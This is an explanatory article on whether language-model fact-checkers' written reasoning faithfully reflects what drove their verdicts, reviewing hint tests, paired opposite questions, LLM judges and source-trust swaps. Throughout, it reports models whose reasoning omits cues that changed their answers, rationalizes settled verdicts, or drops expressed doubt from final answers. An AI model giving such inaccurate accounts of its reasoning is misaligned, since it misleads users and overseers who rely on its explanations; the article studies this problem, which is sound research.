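# Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Language-Model Fact-Checkers

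## How a step-by-step fact-checker works, and what faithful reasoning means

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether evidence supports a factual claim. Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue a passage word by word, now do much of this work, and many of them write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. A reader who wants to know why the model rejected a claim will naturally look there.

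A chain of thought is faithful when it accurately reports what led the model to its answer. It can read well, cite the right figures and end in the right verdict, yet leave out what determined that verdict. Researchers have studied faithfulness mostly on multiple-choice questions, puzzles and arithmetic. They have run far fewer direct tests on fact-checkers, so conclusions about fact-checkers often rest on results from other tasks.

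### One claim from start to finish

Suppose someone claims that violent crime in a city doubled between 2019 and 2023. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the work on such a claim into claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification. Verification means predicting a verdict and producing a justification for it.

Claim detection picks out statements worth checking. In the survey's example, "Over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January" qualifies, but "water is wet" does not. The crime claim clearly qualifies because the public cares about the answer and official figures can settle it.

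The next step is to get evidence. Some systems search for it. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), a pipeline built on small language models, the model writes web queries, summarizes the articles it finds, merges the summaries into one analysis and searches again if the analysis has gaps. In many experiments, researchers skip the search and give the model a fixed set of passages. For the invented claim, suppose the evidence is a single passage of police statistics that lists 412 violent offences in 2019 and 618 in 2023.

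The model now receives a prompt that contains the claim and the evidence, and often some details about the claim's origin. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave their models the claim, its speaker, its date and a packet of passages, and asked for one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information or conflicting evidence. With an instruction to reason first, a model might write:

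1. The evidence gives 412 offences for 2019 and 618 for 2023.
2. 618 divided by 412 is 1.5.
3. Doubling would need a ratio of 2, and 1.5 falls short of it.
4. The evidence refutes the claim.

The verdict is "refuted". Guo and colleagues prefer that word to "false" because most systems never assess the evidence itself. The user may also see a short explanation, called the displayed justification, such as "Police figures show a rise of 50 per cent, which is well short of a doubling."

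Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, built a verifier of this type. It is a small model, with one billion parameters, that reads a document and a claim, writes a short rationale and then answers yes or no. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the rationales for its training examples, and the team kept only the 24,100 examples on which GPT-4o-mini's verdict matched the existing label. The model's balanced accuracy (the average of its scores on supported and unsupported claims) was 78.1 when trained with rationales and 57.5 when trained to give only the verdict. This is good evidence that learning to write reasons helps a small model reach the right verdict, but the comparison doesn't show whether a particular rationale reflects what determined the verdict.

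Other systems arrange the steps differently. The benchmark in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) treats justification and verdict as the output of one stage. In *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a fact-checking competition, a language model receives professional fact-checkers' verdict and writes an article explaining it. The article may be accurate and useful, but it cannot describe how the model reached the verdict, because the verdict came from the fact-checkers.

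### The trace and the justification

A model can be prompted or trained to write out its steps. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks an ordinary model to do so, for instance with the phrase "let's think step by step". A reasoning model does it without being asked, because its developers have trained it, mostly by rewarding correct final answers, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between prompting and training in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*.

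An ordinary model under chain-of-thought prompting puts its steps and its verdict in the same reply. A reasoning model first produces its chain of thought as a separate reasoning trace, then writes an answer that may include a displayed justification. Some models with downloadable weights, such as Qwen 3-4B, show the full trace, but the large commercial AI companies mostly don't provide it. According to *Reasoning models*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation from the GPT-5.5 generation, the company withholds the raw reasoning and offers an optional summary. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's equivalent page for the Claude models, a different model writes the summary. On recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, developers have to request even the summary, and no setting returns the raw chain of thought.

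So a user who checks the crime claim with a commercial reasoning model may read a justification, or another model's summary of the trace, but never the four steps. A factor that decided the verdict can be lost at each step away from the original reasoning. The restriction also affects research. Rao and colleagues did not use OpenAI's o-series models as a source of training rationales because they could not access the raw reasoning. Marketing can blur the difference between a system's reasoning and the text it shows users. *ClaimCheck* offers a downloadable report for reviewing the system's "internal reasoning", but such a report can contain only the text that each module wrote.

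### Four properties that come apart

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's prediction. Fact-checking needs two more terms. Reasoning is grounded if the supplied evidence supports its statements, whatever produced the verdict. A verdict is correct if it matches the reference verdict, which usually comes from a human checker. Guo and colleagues noted that correctness is independent of faithfulness, since a good justification reflects the model's reasoning "regardless of the correctness of the verdict".

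The invented claim, whose reference verdict is "refuted", is enough to distinguish all four. The middle column of the table is stipulated, because nobody can look up the true cause of a real model's verdict.

| Written reasoning | What actually drove the verdict | Verdict | Properties that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Crime rose steeply everywhere in those years, so the claim is probably right." | That general impression | Supported | Faithful only |
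| "A police report in the evidence puts the increase at 104 per cent." (There is no such report.) | The user's remark that crime is out of control | Supported | Plausible only |
| "There were 412 offences in 2019 and 618 in 2023." | The user's remark | Supported | Grounded only |
| "Violent crime fell between 2019 and 2023." | The speaker's name | Refuted | Correct only |
| The four steps above | The speaker's name | Refuted | Correct, grounded and plausible |
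| The four steps above | The comparison of 1.5 with 2 | Refuted | All four |

The last two rows contain identical text, so a reader can't tell them apart. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg say tests of faithfulness should not use human judgments of an explanation's quality, which measure plausibility. Their worst case is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also warn that a claim of "inherent interpretability" needs proof. That warning applies to Rao and colleagues, who call their verifier interpretable because it writes rationales.

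Outside fact-checking, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, tried to count how often correct answers come with unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers with faithful reasoning. Two experts labelled more than a thousand chains of thought that four models had written for questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general fact. They judged the reasoning unfaithful for 185 of the 790 correct answers and faithful for 189 of the 393 wrong ones. These results are a useful warning against treating a correct answer as proof of faithful reasoning. However, the experts relied on visible signs, such as skipped steps and selective explanation, which is the weakness that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. They would probably have judged a trace like the one in the fifth row faithful.

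Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation in words compresses a large computation and loses something, so Jacovi and Goldberg ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that omits an influence may be incomplete without being unfaithful. That distinction offers little reassurance to someone reading a verdict on a politician's claim if the omitted influence was the politician's name.

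### "Faithful" in work on retrieval

Much of the literature on systems that fetch documents and answer from them uses "faithful" differently. *Ragas* (2023), a widely cited set of automatic measures for such systems, calls an answer faithful if its claims can be inferred from the retrieved context, which is groundedness in the vocabulary above. *ragR* (2026), a software package that implements the same measures, keeps this usage. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls summaries faithful if they accurately reflect the source article.

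A grounded answer can still be wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey that treats "grounded" and "faithful" as synonyms, notes that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect context. Suppose the police later revised the city's 2019 count from 412 down to 309. Then 618 would be exactly double the 2019 count and the claim would be true, but the four-step trace would still be perfectly grounded in the outdated page. A high score for this kind of "faithfulness" is useful, but it gives no information about what caused the verdict.

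Citations raise the same problem, because a cited document can support a statement even if the model didn't rely on it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of citations were to documents the model hadn't relied on. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control missing from an existing method and found a rate of roughly one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. The gap between these figures suggests that the rate depends heavily on how it is measured. Both studies concern question answering, so neither provides an estimate for claim verification.

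### Where an experimenter can intervene

Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on what *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls proxies, each with its own assumptions. The usual proxy is an intervention, in which researchers change one thing, run the model again and compare the verdicts. The crime example has five places where they could intervene.

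The earliest point at which an experimenter can test faithfulness is the prompt. The experimenter adds a cue, a detail that should not decide the answer, such as the name of an unpopular politician as the speaker, and leaves the claim and the figures unchanged. If the verdict changes but the reasoning trace still contains only arithmetic, the trace has omitted something that affected the verdict.

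The next three interventions change the reasoning trace, so they need a model that exposes it. A truncation test stops the reasoning after step 1 and has the model give its verdict. If the model already answers "refuted" without having written the ratio, it did not need to write the remaining steps. A corruption test changes step 2 to "618 divided by 412 is 2.1" and lets the model continue. If the verdict is still "refuted", it may not depend on the written ratio, although the experimenter has to exclude runs in which the model notices and corrects the error. A paraphrasing test rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning, so step 2 might become "the later figure is 50% larger than the earlier one". If the verdict then changes, that suggests the exact wording carried information that readers could not see.

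Finally, the experimenter can fix the verdict as "supported" and ask the model to explain it. A fluent argument for that verdict would show that the model can write a justification for an answer it was given. Such text is post-hoc rationalization, which is reasoning that supports an answer already settled on other grounds.

These tests examine only a model's outputs. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that such tests therefore measure whether a model is consistent with itself. Li and colleagues add that a model whose answer changes when someone alters its steps may still use other reasoning that it never writes down. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one. Interpreting a failure still requires a baseline, because verdicts can change for trivial reasons. Pavlíček and colleagues had the same model judge each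 claim five times with the passages in a different order, partly to measure how much its verdicts vary when nothing of substance has changed.

### The claims that researchers use

Experiments on fact-checkers need claims with known verdicts, most of which come from a few collections. FEVER is a large set of claims that annotators wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Its three labels are supports, refutes and not enough information (Jayaweera, Youm and Dorr, 2024, *AMREx*). LLMAggreFact, which *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced, combines ten existing datasets of documents and claims. Language models wrote most of its claims, and each is labelled either supported or unsupported.

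*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is closer to journalism. It contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had examined. Each claim comes with evidence in the form of questions and answers, one of four verdicts, and a written justification. Annotators wrote the justifications, so a model that closely reproduces one has matched a person's reasoning, which doesn't show how the model reached its own verdict.

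PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, rates political statements on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and researchers have built several datasets from its archive. LIAR, an early one, has 12,836 statements. DeVerna and colleagues assembled 24,611 claims from 2007 to October 2024. The PolitiFact and AVeriTeC records include a claim's speaker and date. Both are easy to change in a prompt, and for the crime figures above, changing at least the speaker's name should not change the verdict.

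## Cues that change an answer without appearing in the reasoning

Swapping the speaker's name on a claim and rerunning the fact-checker is a version of the biasing-feature test, or hint test, which researchers first ran on multiple-choice questions. The test has four steps.

1. The model reasons through a question and answers it, with no cue in the prompt.
2. The experimenter adds a cue that favours a different answer, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and runs the model again.
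3. The experimenter keeps only the questions on which the answer moved to the cued option, because reasoning that omits a cue with no effect has omitted nothing important.
4. A person, or another language model, reads the reasoning from those runs and records whether it names the cue as an influence.

Zaman and Srivastava ran the test on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with 500 science questions and the professor cue. The answer moved to the professor's option on 292 questions (58%), and the reasoning mentioned the professor on 59 of those (20%). In a test of a fact-checker, the corresponding figures are the verdict shift rate (the share of verdicts that change when only the cue changes) and the cue mention rate (the share of explanations that name the cue).

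The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael et al., 2023), which studied GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al.) describes one of the cues. Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often picked that position on the question they had to answer, and when it was wrong, they wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the explanations never mentioned the ordering.

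The 36% is the largest loss, not the typical one, and both models are now very old. The tasks were general reasoning questions, so we can infer little about claim verification from the size of the effect. The ordering of options is also an unusual cue because nobody states it in words, and later results suggest that the type of cue matters a great deal. Zaman and Srivastava gave Gemma three cues on 2,376 school science questions. A metadata tag containing the answer changed 2,282 answers, and the reasoning mentioned it in 10 cases. Black squares beside the suggested option changed only 69 answers and were never mentioned. A professor's suggestion changed 1,427 answers and was mentioned in 246 cases. A speaker's name on a claim is more like the professor's suggestion than the squares, so a fact-checker may mention it more often than Turpin's result would suggest.

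The test also needs a version of the prompt without the cue, and sometimes there isn't one. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, built a suite of nine biases and pointed out that the options in a multiple-choice question must appear in some order. The same is true of the evidence passages given to a fact-checker. An experimenter can shuffle them, as Pavlíček and colleagues did, but can't remove the order.

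### Opposite questions, same answer

All of these cues are artificial, so they don't show whether models also fail to report influences that experimenters did not plant. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used prompts with no planted cues. They asked a model "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y bigger than X?" If the two values differ, one answer must be yes and the other no, so a model that answers yes to both has given a bad argument in at least one conversation.

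The team built 4,834 such pairs about measurable facts, such as book lengths, film release dates and city latitudes. They chose obscure subjects to keep the questions hard, required at least two sources for each true value, and used GPT-4o to discard ambiguous pairs. They asked each model every question ten times, instructing it to think step by step before answering.

A model can contradict itself through chance or ignorance, so a pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

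- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. With ten responses to each question, this means that at least 15 of the 20 responses gave the same answer.
- Across all questions of the same type, such as those asking which book is shorter, the model leaned toward yes or toward no by at least five points.
- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

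The conditions select pairs in which a general bias toward one word seems to have overridden what the model could work out when the order of the names was reversed.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (no instruction training) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
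| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The three with the lowest rates are reasoning models, but the rate doesn't depend only on ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as accurate on the questions as Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, but its rate was four times as high.

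Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the lengths of two novels, *The Great Hunt* and *House of Leaves*, and gave *House of Leaves* about 700 pages each time. Asked whether *The Great Hunt* is longer, it usually gave that book more than 800 pages and answered yes. Asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer, it gave *The Great Hunt* about 600 pages and again answered yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its argument instead of its facts, and either argument could seem acceptable on its own. Asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it compared latitudes and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. Asked whether Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, it also answered no in 126 of 200, often on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

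The wording of a question may change which facts a model recalls, in which case its reasoning could accurately reflect poor recall. Arcuschin and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against this explanation. Among the eight models with enough cases to analyse, a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs involved a change of argument with the facts unchanged, which recall can't explain. They also trained a simple statistical predictor on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B before it began to reason. The predictor accounted for about two thirds of the variation between question types in how often the model would answer yes. The model's tendency towards yes or no was therefore partly present before it began reasoning, though the team did not alter the internal activity to test whether the answers would change.

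One of the researchers checked a sample of the surviving pairs by hand and judged about 2% ambiguous. Nine of the sixteen rates in the table are below 2%, so ambiguity could explain part of them, but GPT-4o-mini's 13% is much too high to explain this way.

This test is closer to checking a claim than any other general test of faithfulness. Asking whether *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves* is like checking the claim that it is, with "yes" corresponding to "supported" and "no" to "refuted". An auditor could copy the design by submitting a claim and its negation. For the crime figures, the pair would be "violent crime at least doubled" and "violent crime less than doubled", and a checker that supported both would fail.

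The setting differs from claim verification in an important way because the models had to rely on memory. A fact-checker with 412 and 618 in its prompt has much less room to change the facts, but it can still change the standard, as DeepSeek R1 did when comparing Carson City, Nevada, with Cape May County, New Jersey. Asked whether the city is north of the county, R1 compared the city with the county's northernmost point and answered no in six of ten responses. Asked whether the county is north of the city, it used a latitude nearer the county's middle and answered no all ten times. With a crime claim, a fact-checker could similarly decide which offences count as violent, or whether a 50% rise is close enough to a loose "doubled".

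Fact-checkers usually also have a verdict for missing evidence. When Arcuschin and colleagues let models answer "N/A", the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell from 0.49% to 0.06% for ChatGPT-4o and from 7.42% to 4.76% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It barely changed for GPT-4o-mini and rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An extra verdict therefore helps some models but doesn't eliminate the problem.

A model can also express doubt in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. With reasoning enabled, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave contradictory answers about which of two Indian films came out later and invented different release dates for the more obscure one. It expressed doubt about the dates in about a third of its reasoning traces but in none of its final responses.

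When the evidence is in the prompt, an explanation can also misstate which parts of it influenced the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) found such explanations in medical question answering, and in a social bias task it found explanations that hid the influence of the bias. The study did not test claim verification, but misreporting which evidence influenced a verdict would be a serious fault in a fact-checker.

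### What an omitted cue proves

Researchers agree that models often leave out cues that moved their answers. They disagree about what follows.

Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. One system they discuss does a task close to fact-checking, flagging rumours in short videos and writing out its reasons.

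Part of their case rests on the architecture of language models, which process information along many paths at once and can often reach the same answer by several of them. A chain of thought is a single line of sentences, so it can describe at most one path. Their example is Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal computation found something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" working alongside a more exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the carrying method taught in school.

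Barez and colleagues say a faithful explanation must be sound, its steps must affect the answer, and it must disclose all the relevant causes. They don't require the text to match the computation step by step, but reasoning that leaves out a decisive cue fails the disclosure requirement.

Zaman and Srivastava would not require faithful reasoning to mention the cue, and would call reasoning that omits it incomplete. In their three small models, the reasoning failed to acknowledge the cue in roughly 80% or more of the answers that cues changed. In two larger models, the share was as low as 65%. They then looked for signs that the reasoning in these cases had still affected the answer.

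The simplest experiment replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had been contributing to it. For Llama 3.2 3B with the black squares cue, the answer changed in 58 of 95 cases on school science questions. The effect looks weaker on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no factual questions that is the closest thing in the study to claim verification. With the professor cue, 18% or less of the StrategyQA answers changed in each of the five models, and none changed for Gemma. On those questions, the cue was usually enough to keep the answer the same without the reasoning.

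In another experiment, they trained a model to forget one reasoning step at a time and then asked for the answer without any reasoning. In more than half of the testable cases for Llama 3.2 3B, forgetting at least one of the steps changed the answer. This is their least reliable result. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports substantial scores on the same measure after models forgot irrelevant facts or scrambled text, so some of the effect comes from the forgetting procedure.

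They also tested whether a cue would turn up in the reasoning if the model had more attempts. They drew 128 samples per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions the cue:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

*n* is the number of samples that followed the cue, *c* is the number of those that mentioned it, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor cue, Gemma scored nearly 90% at 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. With the metadata and squares cues, extra attempts made little difference to the small models' scores.

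The formula produces rising scores whenever even one sample mentions the cue, though Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness. If 100 samples follow the cue and 10 mention it, a single trace has a 10% chance of naming the cue, while a batch of 16 has an 84% chance of containing at least one that does. The differences between cues are real, but someone who reads a fact-checker's reasoning normally sees one trace, so the 10% is the relevant number for that reader.

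Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, a method that splits an influence into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that goes around it. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the cued answer:

- Direct effect = p(cued prompt, original reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)
- Indirect effect = p(original prompt, cued reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

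"Cued reasoning" is the text the model wrote when the cue was present, and the analysis used only reasoning that did not mention the cue. For the professor cue, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions. Pasting the cued reasoning into a clean prompt raised the probability of the professor's answer, although neither the reasoning nor the prompt mentioned the professor. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for the metadata tag and smaller for the black squares.

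This is good evidence that the text can carry a cue's influence without naming it, but it doesn't prove that the text did so in the original run. A persuasive argument written only to justify a settled answer would also sway the model when pasted into a clean prompt. The direct effect is more informative here because it measures how far the cue can move the answer while the reasoning stays the same.

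Measurement is a problem for both sides, because most studies rely on a language model to judge whether a trace mentions the cue. Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge with their own labels on 100 traces. The judge and the labels agreed 80% of the time, but the judge found only 31% of the mentions they had found, and only 36% of the mentions it reported matched their labels. Their conclusions held when they restricted two of the experiments to traces containing none of the cue's words. Still, a mention rate from an unchecked judge could be badly wrong.

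Zaman and Srivastava's claim is also more modest than their title suggests. They argue that missing hint words don't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful. They accept that the hint test usefully measures whether a model reports an influence the experimenter knows about. Whether a model reports such influences is most of what matters to a reader of fact-checks.

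### Nudged reasoning

One plausible way for a cue to influence reasoning that never mentions it is by shifting many small choices. As a model writes a chain of thought, it chooses which facts to bring up, how to phrase them, and whether to recheck earlier steps. The cue may make the options that favour one answer slightly more likely each time, without any single sentence looking strange or giving the cue as a reason.

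A cue could change many verdicts without leaving a visible mark on any one reasoning step, because small shifts can add up. In a simplified example, a trace has 15 independent points at which the model may favour the claim or count against it, and the verdict goes with the majority. If each point favours the claim with a probability of 40%, the verdict is "supported" about 21% of the time. If a cue raises that probability to 50%, the verdict is "supported" half the time. Steps in real reasoning aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

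This account also explains the omission without assuming that the model conceals anything. Most sentences in a chain of thought help the model reach an answer, for example by storing an intermediate result or recalling a fact that a later step needs. Naming the professor usually does neither, so training that rewards correct answers does little to encourage a model to mention the professor.

Some of Zaman and Srivastava's observations are consistent with nudging. In one cued trace, an "electrical path" became a physical path that had to stay clear of obstacles. Another skipped options, including glaciers and grasslands, before reaching the cued answer. The researchers also decoded the models' intermediate states into words while the models wrote traces that didn't mention the professor. Words related to the cue appeared at the start of numbered steps and around "however", where reasoning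 can change direction. The method is coarse and doesn't establish cause, so for most cases nudging is still only a hypothesis, though a reasonable one.

### The same claim, posted by a senator

Suppose the prompt for the crime claim now includes the words "posted by a senator", and the verdict moves from "refuted" to "supported" even though the evidence is the same. The new trace doesn't mention the senator. It reads: "Recorded offences rose from 412 to 618. Police records miss many crimes. The claim is broadly accurate."

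If the trace is a rationalization, the senator's name determined the verdict and the remark about police records was added to justify it. If the trace is faithful but incomplete, the name prompted the remark, which then determined the verdict. If the reasoning was nudged, the name made the remark a little more likely and made both the division of 618 by 412 and a final check a little less likely. The published evidence doesn't favour any of these explanations for fact-checkers, because the experiments behind them used general questions.

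A standard hint test can't tell these cases apart, because each produces a changed verdict with no mention of the cue. To distinguish them, an auditor has to control the reasoning, for example by keeping the original four steps, including the ratio of 1.5, and adding only the senator's name to the prompt. If the verdict still moves to "supported", the name can change it without changing the reasoning, which points to rationalization. If the verdict stays at "refuted", the name probably affects it only by changing the reasoning.

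The auditor could then paste the senator version of the trace into a clean prompt, one sentence at a time. A sudden jump at the remark about police records would suggest that one omitted prompt led to one decisive step. A gradual rise would suggest nudging. The two cases differ little, since a nudged trace is also incomplete, and an auditor has little practical reason to separate them.

These finer tests require a model that accepts edited reasoning, and most large commercial services don't even show the raw trace. An outside auditor can still run the claim with and without the senator, repeating each version enough times to measure how much the verdict varies by chance. If the two versions' verdicts differ by more than that, the checker is treating the same two numbers differently depending on who posted them, whatever its reasoning contains.

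## Speaker, source, date and user opinion as unmentioned cues in fact-checking

A working fact-checker meets many details like the senator's name. The prompt for the crime claim might contain any of these:

- the speaker ("posted by a senator")
- the publisher of the evidence, perhaps with a reliability rating
- a date, on the claim or on the evidence
- wording around the claim ("I vaguely remember that crime doubled")
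- the opinion of the user or of someone else ("we think it's true")

Some of these details deserve weight. Statistics on a page from 2021 may have been revised since, and the date of a claim determines which years a phrase like "the last four years" covers. But when the prompt contains both police figures and nobody has revised them, none of these details should change the verdict from "refuted" to "supported".

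An auditor needs two numbers for each cue, the verdict shift rate and the cue mention rate. No published study appears to report both for a claim-verification benchmark. Several studies count verdict changes on real claims, but they either don't ask the model for an explanation or don't examine the one it gives. The two studies that systematically count mentions tested LLM judges, models that rate texts or choose between them.

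### Labels on two competing answers

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash a prompt and two responses, and asked which response was better and why. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit users' plain-language explanations of factual questions, and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added a line about each response, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and a matching line dating the other to 1950. They then swapped the labels and ran the models again, changing nothing else. The models always chose the most likely next word, which removes most random variation.

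A judge that ignores the date labels picks the same text whichever label it has. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was labeled 2025, and in 42 when it was labeled 1950. The verdict shift rate is the difference, 30 points. Gemini's rate was 16 points. On the stories, the rates were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini.

Labels about the author had smaller effects on the factual answers. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 7 points when the labels contrasted a human author with an unknown source, and by 18 points when the human was labeled an expert. None of the explanations mentioned a label. The judges instead gave reasons such as clarity and completeness.

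The paper defines the shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but its figures are net differences in how often the first response won. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so a reported shift of 30 points means that at least 30% of verdicts changed. A shift of that size could not easily be chance, but a shift of 4 points could, since it is a net change of only four pairs in a hundred.

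*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to six judges and six kinds of label. Three researchers worked on both papers, and GPT-4o's date results are identical in each, so the second paper is not an independent replication. The table covers the ELI5 answers, which are closer to fact-checking than the stories are, and shows the percentage of explanations that mentioned each label.

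| Label | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 57 |
| Human or machine source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Author's education | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 7 | 58 | 76 |
| Author's age | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Author's gender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Author's ethnicity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 46 |

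Llama and Gemma both shifted their choices by 37 points towards the newer label, although Llama never mentioned the date and Gemma mentioned it in almost half of its explanations. Qwen mentioned it even more often and shifted by 32 points. Mentioning the date therefore did not protect these judges from its influence. It may still help readers, who can discount Gemma's verdict when its explanation cites the date as a reason but get no such warning from Llama's explanations.

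Conversely, Gemma's and Qwen's outputs often mentioned the author's ethnicity, but the ethnicity labels shifted the models' choices by 0 and −3 points, respectively. Flips in opposite directions could have cancelled out and hidden some influence, but more likely, these two models often repeat whatever the prompt contains. A mention is therefore weak evidence that a cue affected a model's choice.

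These mention rates cover all explanations, whereas a hint test counts only those for answers that changed. A rate of zero still means that no explanation for a changed verdict mentioned the label. Gemma's 46% is hard to interpret, because the explanations that named the date may not be the ones for the verdicts that the date changed.

The date is also the cue most likely to be relevant. A careful person might prefer a 2025 answer about astronomy to one from 1950, so some of that shift may be reasonable. If so, the judges failed by not disclosing the preference.

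### How far a judge resembles a fact-checker

Judging two answers and labelling a claim both require a model to read some text, reach a short verdict and give a reason, but the tasks differ in how much the date label can affect the verdict. The judges had to pick a winner even when two answers were almost equally good, so a slight preference for the newer one could decide the result. They also had no evidence to consult and could not decline to answer, whereas a fact-checker can usually do both.

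The judge's task most resembles that of a fact-checker given two conflicting passages, each labelled with its publisher. Shifts of 30 points are therefore plausible for contested claims but unlikely for claims that a simple calculation settles. The low mention rates seem more likely than the shifts to carry over to fact-checking, because a one-sentence reason looks much the same in both tasks, though nobody appears to have tested this. All the judges are also models from 2025 or earlier.

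### Who published the evidence

Some fact-checking systems attach a reliability rating to each source. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) directly tested how this publisher cue affects claim verification. They took 1,584 claims, with their evidence, from AVeriTeC and two other datasets and swapped the "high" and "low" trust ratings, leaving the passage text and source names unchanged. The models returned a verdict, a confidence level, a one-sentence rationale and, if they needed it, a request for more evidence.

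Su and colleagues argue that a rating should affect how confident the model is and whether it asks for more evidence, while the verdict should depend on what the passages contain. Confidence and requests for evidence moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, but the verdicts also changed. On AVeriTeC, among claims where the model was at least 70% confident in one of the two runs, the swap changed 7.6% of verdicts for Qwen3-4B, 10.5% for Qwen3-8B and 20.3% for Veri-R1, a small model trained specifically to verify claims. The models always chose the most likely next word, so chance should not account for these changes.

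Most of the changes were to or from "not enough information", which is defensible because a checker with only poorly rated sources might reasonably decline to decide. Switches between "supported" and "refuted", which are harder to defend, made up between 13% and 40% of the changes. One claim was that mourners at the funeral of John Lewis, the American civil rights leader, did not practise social distancing. A further-trained version of Qwen3-4B supported the claim at 95% confidence. When the rating of a single Facebook passage rose from low to high, the model refuted the claim, also at 95% confidence. The second verdict was correct, but the passages were identical in both runs.

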